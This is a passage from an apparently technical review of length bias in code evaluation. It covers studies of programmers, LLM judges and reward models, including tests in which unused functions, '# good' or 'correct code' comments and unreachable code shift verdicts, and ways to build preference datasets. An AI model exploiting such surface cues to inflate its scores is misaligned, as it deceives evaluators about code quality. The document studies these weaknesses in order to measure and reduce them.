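Mokhova and colleagues also tested whether language models have stable preferences of this kind. They first asked each of 13 models to choose between two descriptions, such as minimal and extensive commenting. In a separate session, they asked the same model to choose between two programs that matched the descriptions. A model that prefers extensive comments should choose the program that has them.

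The commercial models usually chose programs that didn't match the descriptions they chose. The two choices matched in only 25% of cases for GPT-5 mini, 27% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 35% for Gemini 3 Flash. Random choice would give about 50%. These figures combine all four properties, so they don't establish that the models chose descriptions of short code but then chose long programs. But they mean a developer can't find out how a model will judge comments just by asking it.

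A high match rate can be misleading too. Qwen3-8B scored 90%, but it never kept its original choice when the researchers swapped the order of the two options. It was choosing by position, much as Copilot Arena users tended to choose the top suggestion.

The researchers then gave five of the models the same rating task as the experts. They compared the overall distributions of ratings using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. The table compares the results for the two commercial models with the disagreement among the experts.

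| Property | Disagreement among experts | Divergence, GPT-5 mini | Divergence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commenting | 1.93 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Modularity | 1.81 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Complexity | 1.67 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Readability | 1.49 | 0.04 | 0.26 |

Both models' ratings differed most from the experts' on commenting. The spread of GPT-5 mini's ratings nearly matched the experts' for readability, but not for comments. A developer who uses only an overall figure to compare an LLM judge with people could therefore miss a difference in how they rate comments. The divergence doesn't show whether the models favored comments more or less than the experts did.

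A similar spread doesn't mean that a model agrees with people about particular programs, either. GPT-5 mini had the closest overall match of the five models, but its ratings still differed from the experts' average by 1.85 points per pair. This figure isn't directly comparable with the experts' own disagreement of 1.74, because it compares a model with an average rather than individuals with each other. In the Fibonacci example, the ratings of 5, 1 and 1 average 2.33, so a model that answered 2 would be only 0.33 away, even though none of the experts chose 2. Models that stick to the middle of the scale can therefore appear to agree with the experts more closely than the experts agree with each other.

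The researchers also read 20 complexity pairs on which GPT-5 mini had disagreed with at least one expert. Although these pairs differed in efficiency, the model sometimes justified its choice by citing comments or readability, and sometimes chose an inefficient program because the code looked simpler. This small sample of disagreements can't show how often the problem occurs, but it does show how comments can affect a judgement about efficiency.

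### When a preference becomes a bias

The four studies differ in what the choosers knew and could check.

| Study | Were the answers equally correct? | Could people run the code? | Did they see both versions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues | unknown | only after choosing | yes |
| *BigCodeArena* | often not | yes | yes |
| Li, Treude and Turel | yes, on LeetCode's tests | yes | no, only one |
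| Mokhova and colleagues | nearly identical behaviour in rewritten pairs | they rated it by reading | yes, with the difference labelled |

Only the first of these studies gives a direct estimate for length, and it has the least control over correctness. The two experiments keep correctness much closer to equal, but they test comments that someone might reasonably want. In none of the four studies do programmers choose between two equally useful answers without being told which one is padded.

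A counterfactual pair with needless comments would do this. A third version with the same number of useful comments would also show whether programmers respond to the content of comments. Börstler and Paech's finding makes it plausible that needless comments would win votes, but they measured how readable the code seemed, not which program people would choose.

It would also help to know what programmers do with an answer after choosing it. Chi and colleagues suggest that future versions of their tool could measure persistence, or how much of an accepted suggestion remains in the file later. If a programmer accepts the longer temperature function and the check for an empty list is still there a month later, the extra lines were probably worth having. If the programmer deletes most of the comments within a minute, they voted for an answer that included lines they didn't want.

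## How automated judges react when code grows but its behaviour does not

Researchers have tested LLM judges and reward models with several versions of the counterfactual test that the studies of programmers lacked. They change a program's text without changing what it does, then ask for a new grade. If the judge is grading correctness, the grade should stay the same.

Suppose a task requires a ValueError for an empty list of temperatures. The brief average function fails that requirement, and it still fails with an unused function above it:

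```python
def count_vowels(text):
    return sum(letter in "aeiou" for letter in text)

def average(readings):
    return sum(readings) / len(readings)
```

A judge that called the two-line version incorrect should also call this longer one incorrect. If asked about overall quality, though, it could fairly give the longer version a lower score, because the next programmer to read it will wonder what `count_vowels` is for. The cleanest experiments therefore ask only about correctness.

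### Unused functions in five languages

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested six LLM judges on programs that people had submitted to AtCoder Beginner Contest, a programming competition. For each of C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, they took one correct and one incorrect submission for each of 200 problems, or 2,000 programs in all. The incorrect programs ran but gave wrong answers. The researchers removed the existing comments and showed the judges each program with its problem description. They asked each judge to reason through the code, including edge cases, and then call it correct or incorrect.

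They then altered every program in six ways and asked the judges again. One alteration inserted an unused function taken from a correct solution to a different problem. Another replaced every variable name with 24 random letters. The other four added comments that labelled the program "correct code", attributed it to an expert, attributed it to a beginner, or misdescribed what it does.

The unused function is the closest to pure padding, and it didn't consistently help. On Python, it led both judges to make more mistakes, but it made GPT-4o stricter and Gemini 2.0 Flash more lenient. GPT-4o's accuracy on correct programs fell from 84.7% to 77.7%, though it also caught slightly more broken ones. Gemini's accuracy on incorrect programs fell from 63.5% to 56.8%, though it also accepted slightly more working ones.

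The share of all programs that a judge calls correct, rightly or wrongly, measures this difference. The table, calculated from the researchers' accuracy figures, shows how many percentage points that share rose or fell after they added one unused function.

| Judge | C++ | Python | Java | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −1.9 | −5.6 | −0.3 | −2.8 | −3.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.7 | −5.5 | +1.3 | −2.5 | −0.9 |
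| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +2.0 | +4.3 | +2.9 | +1.9 | +4.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +1.4 | −1.5 | +5.0 | −2.0 | +2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.6 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.1 | −4.1 | +3.0 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

In every language, Gemini became more lenient and GPT-4o became stricter, though barely in Java. The other four judges varied. Each accuracy figure covers 200 programs, so the smaller changes could easily be noise.

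In Python, the odd case, five of the six judges accepted fewer programs after the irrelevant function was added. If judges rewarded length alone, Python should have shown the largest gains, because its programs were much shorter originally and the function lengthened them by 64% on average, compared with about 20% in the other languages. Moon and colleagues suggest that an irrelevant function may make a judge doubt that the program is coherent or complete, which would offset any credit for length. That fits the Python results, since the function made up more than a third of the padded program.

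In one example, a group has to travel through six cities using five kinds of transport, each with a limited capacity. A five-line program finds the smallest capacity and uses it to calculate the travel time. An automated judge correctly accepted this program but rejected it after the researchers added an unused function.

### More functions and longer names

The researchers next inserted up to eight unused functions into the Python programs and used Gemini as the only judge. The lengths below appear to be in characters.

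| Unused functions | Average length of incorrect programs | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 365 | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 576 | 81.6% | 43.2% |
| 2 | 615 | 82.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 | 1,020 | 85.0% | 50.3% |
| 6 | 1,501 | 88.2% | 55.1% |
| 8 | 1,975 | 89.3% | 53.4% |

With six or eight functions, Gemini accepted more than half of the broken programs. The trend isn't perfectly smooth. Adding a second function made little difference, perhaps because the programs with two functions were barely longer than those with one.

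Much of this effect does not show up in overall accuracy. Gemini's accuracy stayed at 71.6% when two unused functions were added, because the additional working programs it accepted offset the additional broken ones. With eight unused functions, its accuracy was 68.0%. A developer who checked only whether padding lowered a judge's accuracy could miss a large shift towards leniency.

These grades also imply a preference between two copies of the same program. Suppose a developer picks whichever copy the judge calls correct and tosses a coin when both get the same grade. The padded copy's chance of being picked is then 50% plus half the difference between the two acceptance rates. For a broken Python program with eight unused functions, Gemini's acceptance rates of 53.4% for the padded copy and 36.5% for the original give the padded copy about a 58% chance, which is length bias in the strict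 sense. For a working Python program with one unused function, GPT-4o's grades would give the padded copy only a 46.5% chance, a bias towards the shorter answer.

The results for multiple unused functions don't show how judges other than Gemini would respond. A single unused function made only Gemini more lenient on Python, so GPT-4o might well have become even stricter with eight. Moon and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of length and apparent complexity. The added functions were competent code, and a judge might give credit for that. Padding the same programs with meaningless comments of equal length would help to distinguish the two effects.

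Longer variable names had a similar effect. The researchers replaced the names in the Python programs with random strings of 1 to 48 letters. One-letter names made Gemini stricter, but names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length. Length can't be the whole explanation, because a random two-letter name is often no longer than the name it replaces. Across all six judges and five languages, random 24-letter names shifted accuracy in the lenient direction in 80% of cases.

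### What the extra text claims

Some of the shortest additions had the largest effects. The next table, like the first, shows the change in the share of programs called correct, here by each of four judges on Python.

| Alteration | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment saying "correct code" | +9.8 | +10.1 | +17.0 | +29.9 |
| Comment crediting an expert | +1.1 | +2.5 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
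| Comment blaming a beginner | −6.5 | −4.0 | −8.6 | −0.5 |
| Comments misdescribing the program | −21.8 | −12.0 | −10.2 | −17.0 |
| One unused function | −5.6 | +4.3 | −1.5 | −2.0 |

A comment with the words "correct code" affected every judge in the table more than an unused function did, although the function added many times more text. With the comment, Llama 3.1 70B accepted far more programs, both correct and incorrect, so its accuracy rose from 49.0% to 83.3% on correct programs but fell from 83.5% to 58.1% on incorrect ones.

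The comments about experts and beginners are a useful control because both are single sentences of similar length. GPT-4o accepted slightly more programs with the expert comment and clearly fewer with the beginner comment. The comments that misdescribed the program added two or three lines and lowered acceptance the most. If these judges had responded mainly to size, all the comments would have shifted acceptance in the same direction.

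In real code answers, models often describe their own work in comments or in the surrounding prose, and a longer answer has more room for claims such as "handles all edge cases". An automated judge that gives higher scores for such claims will favour longer answers even if length itself has no effect on its scores, and cutting the unused code would not fix this.

Judges can also change their verdicts after edits that have little to do with length. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) took correct programs that GPT-4 had accepted and rewrote them without changing their behaviour. GPT-4 rejected 21% of the rewritten Java programs and 36% of the Python ones. The researchers inserted useless code only when no other rewrite was possible, in fewer than a fifth of cases. Because GPT-4 had accepted every original program, any change of verdict had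 to be a rejection. The results are therefore good evidence that GPT-4's verdicts are unstable, but they can't show whether it tends to favour shorter code.

### Writing tests before grading

Padding might influence a judge less if the judge has to work through specific inputs. Moon and colleagues tried this with Gemini on Python programs. They first asked the model to write at least three tests from the problem description, each with an input and the expected output. They then gave it the tests and the program and asked whether the program was correct. Nothing ran the code, so Gemini had to work out the results by reading it.

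Writing tests considerably reduced the effect of misleading comments. These comments lowered the share of programs Gemini accepted by 11.9 percentage points without tests and by 3.4 points with them. The effect of the comment "correct code" also shrank, from 10.1 points to 7.4. But writing tests did not reduce the effect of an unused function, the alteration closest to pure padding, which was 4.3 points without tests and 4.6 with them.

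It also lowered Gemini's average accuracy on the unaltered programs from 71.6% to 66.8%, mainly because Gemini rejected more of the working ones. Actually running the tests would prevent unused functions from affecting the verdict, since they can't change a program's output.

### Reward models and shortened code

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, made changes of this kind to the answers in RewardBench. They tested ten reward models that ranked near the top of that benchmark in December 2024. Seven of the models give each answer a score, while the other three read both answers and pick one. For the Python pairs, the researchers used a program called a minifier, which shortens code by renaming variables and removing unnecessary spaces. It would turn the checked average function into something like this:

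```python
def average(A):
 if not A:raise ValueError('average needs at least one reading')
 return sum(A)/len(A)
```

The table shows how often the ten models preferred the better answer before and after this change and three others.

| Version of the pair | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 96% | 99% |
| Both answers minified | 62% | 88.5% | 96% |
| "# bad" after every line of both | 60% | 92% | 99% |
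| "# bad" in the better answer, "# good" in the worse | 10% | 27% | 63% |
| Each answer followed by the other's code | 13% | 48% | 81% |

Minifying the code lowered the accuracy of nine models and raised that of one. Six models changed by three percentage points or less, but one fell from 80% to 62%. The test measures whether a ranking stays the same when the code's appearance changes, not whether models prefer longer code. Wu and colleagues shortened both answers, so the longer one would usually still be longer, and a model that always preferred length could give the same rankings as before. To measure a preference for length, they would have to minify only one answer and see whether its score fell.

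The comments again affected the judges mainly through their wording. Adding "# bad" to every line of both answers left the median accuracy at 92%. Changing the word to "good" in the worse answer cut the median to 27%, although this added only one letter per line. Eight of the ten models then chose the worse answer more than half the time.

The test in the last row comes closest to removing length as an explanation. The researchers added each answer's code to the end of the other. Python never reaches the added code, because the original answer ends by returning a result. Both answers now contain the same code in a different order, so they are nearly the same length. A model that correctly identified which lines would run should have been unaffected, but median accuracy fell to 48%. For most of these models, unreachable code reduced accuracy far more than minification did, even with almost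 no difference in length between the answers.

The researchers reduced some of this instability by training a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. The training data came from open-ended conversations, but the benefit carried over to other tasks. On RewardBench's coding and arithmetic questions, the average drop in accuracy caused by the changes shrank from 20.7 percentage points to 15.8.

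Another way to shorten code is to remove comments. *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025) did this with 12 classes and had nine language models grade the results. Every model lowered at least one grade, but because the grades were for quality, a lower one wasn't necessarily a mistake. The language models reacted less to the missing comments than an older readability classifier did, partly because that classifier measures how many words the comments share with the code.

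### Telling a judge that an answer is long

*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, April 2026) audits LLM judges for software tasks. It uses 5,352 pairs from CodeJudgeBench, covering code generation, code repair and test generation. For each pair, the judge has to choose between a correct answer and an incorrect one. The researchers ran every pair in both orders with two small judges, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B.

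One test of verbosity added a note to the prompt saying that the first answer was "extended, highly detailed" and the second was concise, without making any code longer. The result was the opposite of ordinary length bias. On code generation, the first answer's share of verdicts fell from about 46% to 39% for Qwen3-4B, and from about 58% to 29% for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B.

The note always described the first answer as the long one, so the effects of position and verbosity are hard to separate. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B already favoured the first answer on these tasks, and the note may have weakened that preference as well as conveying something about length. The wording mattered, because a note that described the first answer as having a confident, constructive tone raised that answer's share to about 92%. To measure the effect of calling an answer long, the researchers would also have to attach that description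 to the second answer.

Neither small model was a dependable judge. Qwen3-4B gave a usable verdict on only 44% of the pairs, and Zhao and colleagues left the rest out of their accuracy figures. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B nearly always gave a verdict, but on code generation it repeated that verdict only 59% of the time when asked again. When a model can barely tell which program is correct, a note in the prompt can easily change its verdict.

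The audit also tested a stronger GPT judge, but reported results only for pairs with the correct answer first. The verbosity note lowered its accuracy on code generation from 80.0% to 70.0%. The drop was about eight percentage points on easy pairs and 14 on hard ones, which suggests that presentation matters more when correctness is difficult to judge. Without results for the reverse order, it is unclear how often the same note would have helped the judge reject a wrong first answer.

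### Newer judges and real answers

The most direct test, the one with unused functions, used judges from 2024 and early 2025, and there seems to be no replication on 2026 models. Newer judges might resist padding better or penalise it too heavily, as some newer reward models did when Fein and colleagues lengthened correct maths answers.

Judges also differed in recent work outside code. Three of the judges in *Judging the Judges* favoured filler, but a Claude model slightly preferred the shorter answers (−0.12) and GPT-4o was almost neutral (−0.04). Anyone using an LLM judge for code should test that particular model on both correct and incorrect programs, because a judge can become more lenient without losing much accuracy.

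Even a perfect replication would show only that a judge responds to useless length, not that most of the length in real answers is useless, because the researchers chose what to add. Real answers rarely contain a function from an unrelated contest problem. Goel and colleagues found blocks they could remove without failing a test, but only 11.5% of those blocks made no difference on any input tried. A judge that gives too much credit for padding could still be right to choose the longer answer in many real pairs.

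Researchers could delete blocks like those 11.5% from the agents' code, instead of adding padding, and ask a judge to grade both versions. The difference in grades would reflect the kind of waste that models actually produce.

Code that doesn't affect a program's behaviour isn't necessarily waste. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026), a study of how models read badly named code, points out that renaming a variable can make a program harder to read without changing its behaviour. Deleting a good comment can do the same. A judge that lowers its correctness grade after either change has made a mistake, but lowering a readability grade may be reasonable. *Beyond Passing Tests* warns that length bias can also distort readability scores, which hidden tests can't check.

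## How preference datasets for code treat length

A reward model learns from whatever distinguishes the preferred answers in its training pairs. If the preferred code is usually longer, the model can score well by favouring length, even when the extra lines had nothing to do with the label. The risk depends on how dataset builders decide which answer is better. For code, they use test results, human votes, ratings by a language model, and edits that real projects have accepted.

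| Source of the label | Why the preferred code may be longer | Why it may be shorter | What the label can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | the failing program leaves out a case | the failing program is a long wrong attempt | anything the tests don't exercise |
| Human votes | voters want the extra features or trust bulk | voters want code they can read quickly | faults that voters overlook |
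| LLM ratings | the judge rewards detail or bulk | the judge dislikes clutter | errors the judge can't find |
| Accepted edits | a fix adds a check | a clean-up deletes repeated code | why the project needed the edit |

### Labels from tests and from developers

Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, compared several of these sources. Their benchmark, CodePrefBench, has 1,364 pairs of programs. In 660 pairs, one program passes its tests and the other fails. In 352, one runs faster, and in 207, one has a security flaw that a code-checking tool detects. For the other 145, developers chose the program they would use.

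Test results don't depend on anyone's impression of length, but the choice of programs can still make length correlate with correctness. In the 660 correctness pairs, a language model wrote the failing program and a person wrote the passing one. If people and models write programs of different lengths for these tasks, length will predict the label for a reason unrelated to correctness. Speed has no fixed relation to length. In one pair, the shorter program is faster because it uses Python's built-in function for counting characters instead of a hand-written loop, but a faster algorithm can also take more lines.

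The researchers also had 18 developers judge the pairs with known answers. Three developers judged each pair, and the researchers took the majority view, counting an undecided pair as half correct. The last two columns below are calculated from the researchers' figures.

| Which program is... | Accuracy | Undecided pairs | Accuracy on decided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 84.9% | 19% | 93% |
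| faster | 74.9% | 11% | 78% |
| more secure | 59.7% | 74% | 87% |

The developers usually picked the secure program when they saw a difference, but in about three-quarters of the pairs they saw none. With votes like these, most security fixes would count as ties, and any lines a fix added would get no credit. Lack of time doesn't explain the missed differences, because each developer spent an average of 7.8 minutes on a pair, and about nine on pairs that concerned speed or security, far longer than Copilot Arena's users took to vote.

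The developers also missed small omissions. In one pair, they couldn't decide between two programs, although one fails when the input is zero, the kind of fault an extra check often fixes. The best language models of 2024 showed the opposite pattern, scoring only 68.9% on correctness but 99.5% on security. So the choice of labeller partly determines which extra lines a reward model learns to reward.

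For the 145 preference pairs, Liu and colleagues sampled eight answers per task from one model and kept the two with the largest edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one into the other). A much longer program is always many changes away from a short one, so this rule favours pairs of unequal length. That would make the pairs useful for studying length bias, but the researchers don't report how often the developers chose the longer program. They also dropped every pair on which the three developers' preferences conflicted, which may well have removed disagreements about comments or structure.

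Vote datasets also differ widely in output length. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) uses three and reports a median length of 108 for code completions, 531 for requested edits and 5,491 for chat. A length effect estimated on completions may not hold for chat answers, which are about fifty times as long.

### Labels from a language model

Ratings by a language model are much cheaper than human ratings. *CodeUltraFeedback* (2024) has 10,000 programming requests with four answers each, from a pool of 14 models. GPT-3.5 ranked the answers on five coding preferences and gave each a score and written feedback. Training a version of CodeLlama on this data improved its score on the HumanEval+ tests, so the ratings carried some information about correctness.

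The ratings also reflect the judge's preferences. GPT-3.5 generally rated its own answers and GPT-4's above those by open models, which may reflect real quality or a preference for its own work. If its answers also tended to be longer or shorter than the others, self-preference would look like a preference about length. The main results of *CodeUltraFeedback* compare models rather than answer lengths, so they can't distinguish between these two preferences.

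Newer judges may add only a little length bias to that of people. *DeepRepoQA* (2026) had people and language models score the same answers to questions about code repositories. The language models were stricter than the people at every length, but slightly less so for longer answers. The correlation between length and the gap in scores was 0.18, so length accounted for about 3% of the variation in that gap. The answers explained existing code, and a judge may treat long programs differently.

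### Edits that add lines and edits that remove them

When a project accepts an edit, its maintainers have implicitly judged the new version better than the old one. The two versions make a preference pair, and the better one may be longer or shorter depending on the purpose of the edit. Suppose a web page shows sensor logs, and this function reads the file that the user names:

```python
def read_log(name):
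    return (LOG_DIR / name).read_text()
```

A user who types `../passwords.txt` can read a file outside the log folder. A security fix adds three lines (assuming that `LOG_DIR` is a full path):

```python
def read_log(name):
    path = (LOG_DIR / name).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(LOG_DIR):
        raise ValueError("file is outside the log folder")
    return path.read_text()
```

Cleaning up code usually shortens it. Liu and colleagues show a ten-line function that counts words with a loop, and a four-line revision that does the same with Python's `Counter`.

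An edit's purpose doesn't determine whether it makes code longer or shorter, though. Some security fixes barely change the length, such as replacing the old hash function SHA-1 with SHA-256, and some clean-ups add lines by splitting a tangled function in two. A reward model that learned "longer is safer" would pick the right version of the log reader but have no basis for choosing between the hash functions.

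Liu and colleagues' training method, CodeFavor, draws its code pairs from two kinds of edit. For 20,641 pairs, a language model rewrote commits (recorded changes to a project's code) as short before-and-after examples. For the other 41,595, a small model wrote a program and a larger model improved it.

The instructions to the critic may skew these labels towards short code. The researchers tell it to look for faults in correctness, efficiency, security or conciseness, but not to worry about "trivial pitfalls" such as missing input validation and documentation. A critic following these instructions could shorten the commented average function but would have no reason to add the empty-list check to the brief one. The researchers give no line counts, so the size of any skew is unknown.

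They also removed comments from the critic's pairs, because comments can make faulty code "sound right". In their experiments, models trained without comments chose the correct program less often when the test programs had comments. One model's accuracy fell from 63.0% to 59.1%, and another's fell from 59.5% to 53.3%. Removing comments removes one common kind of padding, but a model trained this way also can't learn when a comment is useful enough to include.

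### How Themis builds its pairs

*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) presents the largest open collection of code preferences, with about 354,000 training pairs in eight programming languages. The pairs cover five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, readability and maintainability (treated as one), and security. A separate benchmark has 8,866 pairs in the same languages.

Just over a third of the training pairs (126,586) come from commits. The researchers took changes to single files, searched the commit messages for terms linked to each criterion, and trained classifiers to find similar changes. They kept edits that the projects had merged and not later reversed. Several language models then reviewed each change, and the researchers discarded any that had more than one purpose or no clear purpose. The training commits predate March 2019, while the benchmark commits are later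 and come from other projects.

The search terms confirm that edits for a single criterion can either lengthen or shorten code. Those for maintainability include "dead code", "duplication" and "unused variable", which suggest deletions, but also "omitted error" and "test coverage", which suggest additions. For security, "input validation" usually means more code, while "remove secret" may mean less.

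Requiring a single purpose makes these pairs much better evidence than ordinary votes, because a padded edit with no clear benefit should fail the review. But the method loses the context that made the edit necessary. The original commit has no user request, so a language model writes one afterwards, with instructions to make it equally likely to lead a developer to either version. A project may have added a null check after a real crash, yet the invented request must not favour the version with the check. That longer version is still labelled as better, so a reward model could learn to score code with the check higher even in programs where a null can never occur.

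In 77,153 of the other pairs, the preferred code comes from a relevant search result and the rejected code from a near miss, so the label mostly reflects relevance. In another 54,969, a language model inserted bugs into working code. Most of the rest are synthetic security fixes or contest programs, including pairs in which the preferred program is at least five times as efficient as the rejected one.

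### Scoring one quality at a time

A reward model that gives one overall score has to strike a fixed balance between the log reader's extra safety and its extra lines. Paul and colleagues avoid this by including the criterion in the model's input. If *x* is the request, *c* the criterion and *r* the score, the model's probability that answer A is better than answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(c, x, A) - r(c, x, B)\big)$$

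This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, but the scores can now change with the criterion. Suppose the model scores the two log readers as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Criterion in the prompt | Two-line version | Five-line version | Chance that the longer one is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 1.0 | 2.0 | 73% |
| Maintainability | 1.5 | 0.8 | 33% |

The same model prefers the longer answer on one question and the shorter answer on the other, without contradiction. During training, about 65% of the pairs came with one criterion, 20% with all of them and 15% with none. The criteria descriptions never mention length. The security description lists input validation and error handling, and the maintainability description lists clear names, modular code and comments "where necessary", so a maintainable answer may be the longer one.

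The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, picked the preferred program in 94.3% of the benchmark's pairs for correctness, 85.0% for speed, 95.2% for memory, 87.6% for maintainability and 94.6% for security. Athene-RM-70B, the existing reward model with the best average, scored 87.7% on correctness but between 67% and 78% on the other four.

The researchers then retrained the version with eight billion parameters in different ways. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

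| Version | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Maintainability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training, one criterion named | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 |
| Same model, all criteria listed | 90.9 | 81.1 | 92.0 | 82.5 | 91.4 |
| Trained without naming criteria | 90.6 | 80.8 | 91.0 | 82.1 | 91.9 |
| Trained on correctness pairs only | 90.3 | 58.8 | 70.1 | 62.3 | 75.6 |
| Trained on maintainability pairs only | 76.6 | 60.2 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 67.7 |
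| Trained on security pairs only | 78.7 | 60.1 | 73.1 | 58.8 | 87.3 |

Naming the criterion helped most on maintainability, raising accuracy by four percentage points, as one would expect if a single overall score had been giving too much credit to additions. But the gain was modest, and the model still got 82.1% on maintainability and 91.9% on security without a named criterion. The criterion mattered more in CodeFavor's experiments, where leaving it blank cut accuracy on security from 95.2% to 82.6% for one model and from 91.8% to 73.9% for another.

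The last two rows offer an indirect test of length bias. If secure versions are mostly longer and maintainable ones mostly shorter, a model that learned only "longer is better" from security pairs would get most maintainability pairs wrong. The model trained only on security pairs got 58.8% of the maintainability pairs right, and the model trained only on maintainability pairs got 67.7% of the security pairs right. Either the two criteria favor opposite lengths less often than the examples suggest, or the models learned something besides length. Paul and colleagues don't report line counts, which would help show which explanation is correct.

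### A possible shortcut

Naming the criterion also creates a new risk, because a model could learn a separate length rule for each criterion, such as preferring longer code for security and shorter code for maintainability. It would score well on any benchmark whose pairs follow the same pattern, but would fail on a security fix that deletes lines.

The maintainability results are somewhat concerning because they suggest that some of what the largest model learned is specific to the way the researchers mined commits. Of the benchmark's 1,499 maintainability pairs, the researchers mined 1,371 from commits themselves, and the model got 90.2% of these right. It got 59.4%, not far above chance, on the other 128, which an earlier team had collected and checked with a code-analysis tool. These independent pairs are hard for every model, and Athene-RM-70B also fell, from 77.5% to 53.9%. But the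 largest model's lead over Athene was about 13 points on the mined pairs and only five or six on the independent ones. It could have learned a length pattern, a typical kind of edit, or a side effect of the filtering.

Security accuracy held up much better. The largest model got 94.0% on the mined commits and 96.0% on 173 pairs from CodePrefBench. Preferring longer code could also produce this result if the fixes in both sets add lines, but length is less likely to explain accuracy this high because some fixes only replace one function call with another.

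Paul and colleagues also tested robustness with correct and incorrect programs that other researchers had altered to fool automated judges. The largest model chose the correct program in 81% to 83% of pairs, depending on the language, while the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, did so in 50% to 53%, close to chance. The results combine all the alterations, so they don't show how the models react to padding alone, whereas the experiment with unused functions did show this for LLM judges.

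In another evaluation, the models ranked 40 attempts at each of several contest problems. The largest model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.50 to 0.54 with the test results, so it misranked many programs. Comparing the lengths of those programs would show whether the errors favour long code, as they seemed to in *CodeScaler*.

### The missing length counts

Neither Themis nor CodeFavor reports the lengths of preferred and rejected code or describes balancing them. Paul and colleagues limit training answers to 4,096 tokens and remove very simple programs. They also show that their benchmark's answers are longer than those in earlier benchmarks. But these facts don't show whether preferred code is longer than rejected code, because a dataset of long programs can still have equal lengths within each pair.

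*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), which studies general text, reports that preferred answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, with medians of 739 and 716. It concludes that length alone can't distinguish the two groups.

A code dataset's builders should report, for each criterion, how often the preferred version is longer and by how much, because an overall average can hide the pattern. If 100 security fixes each add four lines and 100 clean-ups each remove four, the average difference is zero, yet length predicts every label once the criterion is known. The builders could also report the gap in each model's accuracy between pairs where the preferred version is longer and pairs where it is shorter, which would show directly whether the model favours longer or shorter code. The Themis pairs are public, so anyone could calculate their length differences by criterion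 now.

### Pairs that would separate substance from verbosity

Inserting bugs into working programs is probably the best existing way to teach a model about substance without also teaching it a length preference. The instructions for the 54,969 such pairs in Themis require the language model to preserve the code's surface structure as far as possible and not to add or remove features. The two versions should therefore be nearly the same length, though the researchers don't report checking this. Commit pairs cover a wider range of qualities and include real additions and deletions, so they are better for learning what maintainers value, but their lengths need checking first.

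Neither kind teaches a model that padding is worthless, because that requires two programs that do the same thing, one of which has removable lines. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) comes close by pairing the longest and shortest solutions to each of 3,349 programming problems. But it measures conciseness by length alone, so a model learns to prefer the shorter solution whether the longer one contains padding or a check that the tests never exercise. Mokhova and colleagues' 765 commenting pairs also come close, but the ratings don't record whether the comments were useful.

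Dataset builders could draw better pairs from the speed pairs in both benchmarks. Many of these contain two correct programs, and the builders could select those that run equally fast but differ in length. Because tests can miss what extra lines do, the builders would also have to check those lines as Goel and colleagues did, by removing them and trying further inputs.

Some of the resulting pairs would need to be labeled as ties, which current datasets rarely allow. Liu and colleagues excluded ties from CodePrefBench as too ambiguous, and the formula used to train the Themis models requires a winner in every pair. A tie is often the right label for padding. Adding seven redundant comments to a correct function doesn't change its correctness, so a dataset with named criteria could label that pair a tie on correctness and a win for the shorter version on maintainability.

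## What happens when length is penalised

Besides building better preference pairs, researchers have tried to reduce the reward for length directly. Some subtract a *length penalty* that grows with the answer's length, and others change what the reward model can learn about length. For code, the main question is whether programs stay correct as they get shorter. Most experiments so far concern general questions, so they provide only indirect evidence.

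### How much of the reward came from length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the benefit of preference training came from longer answers. The researchers trained a reward model on each of three datasets, then used PPO to train a seven-billion-parameter language model towards higher rewards. The first dataset, WebGPT, has general questions with human preferences. The second, Stack, has technical questions from StackExchange websites and treats the answer with more upvotes as better. The third, RLCD, has conversations in which a language model was instructed to write both the good and the bad answers.

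The researchers grouped the answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each band before and after training. If training only makes answers longer, they move into higher bands but the average reward within each band stays the same. Any increase in reward within a band must come from something besides length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
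| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain within length bands | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Length accounted for almost all of the gain on WebGPT but less than half of it on Stack. Singhal and colleagues suggest that technical answers may depend more on their content, but they also note that the Stack answers were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

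For the last row, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

$$R^* = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|$$

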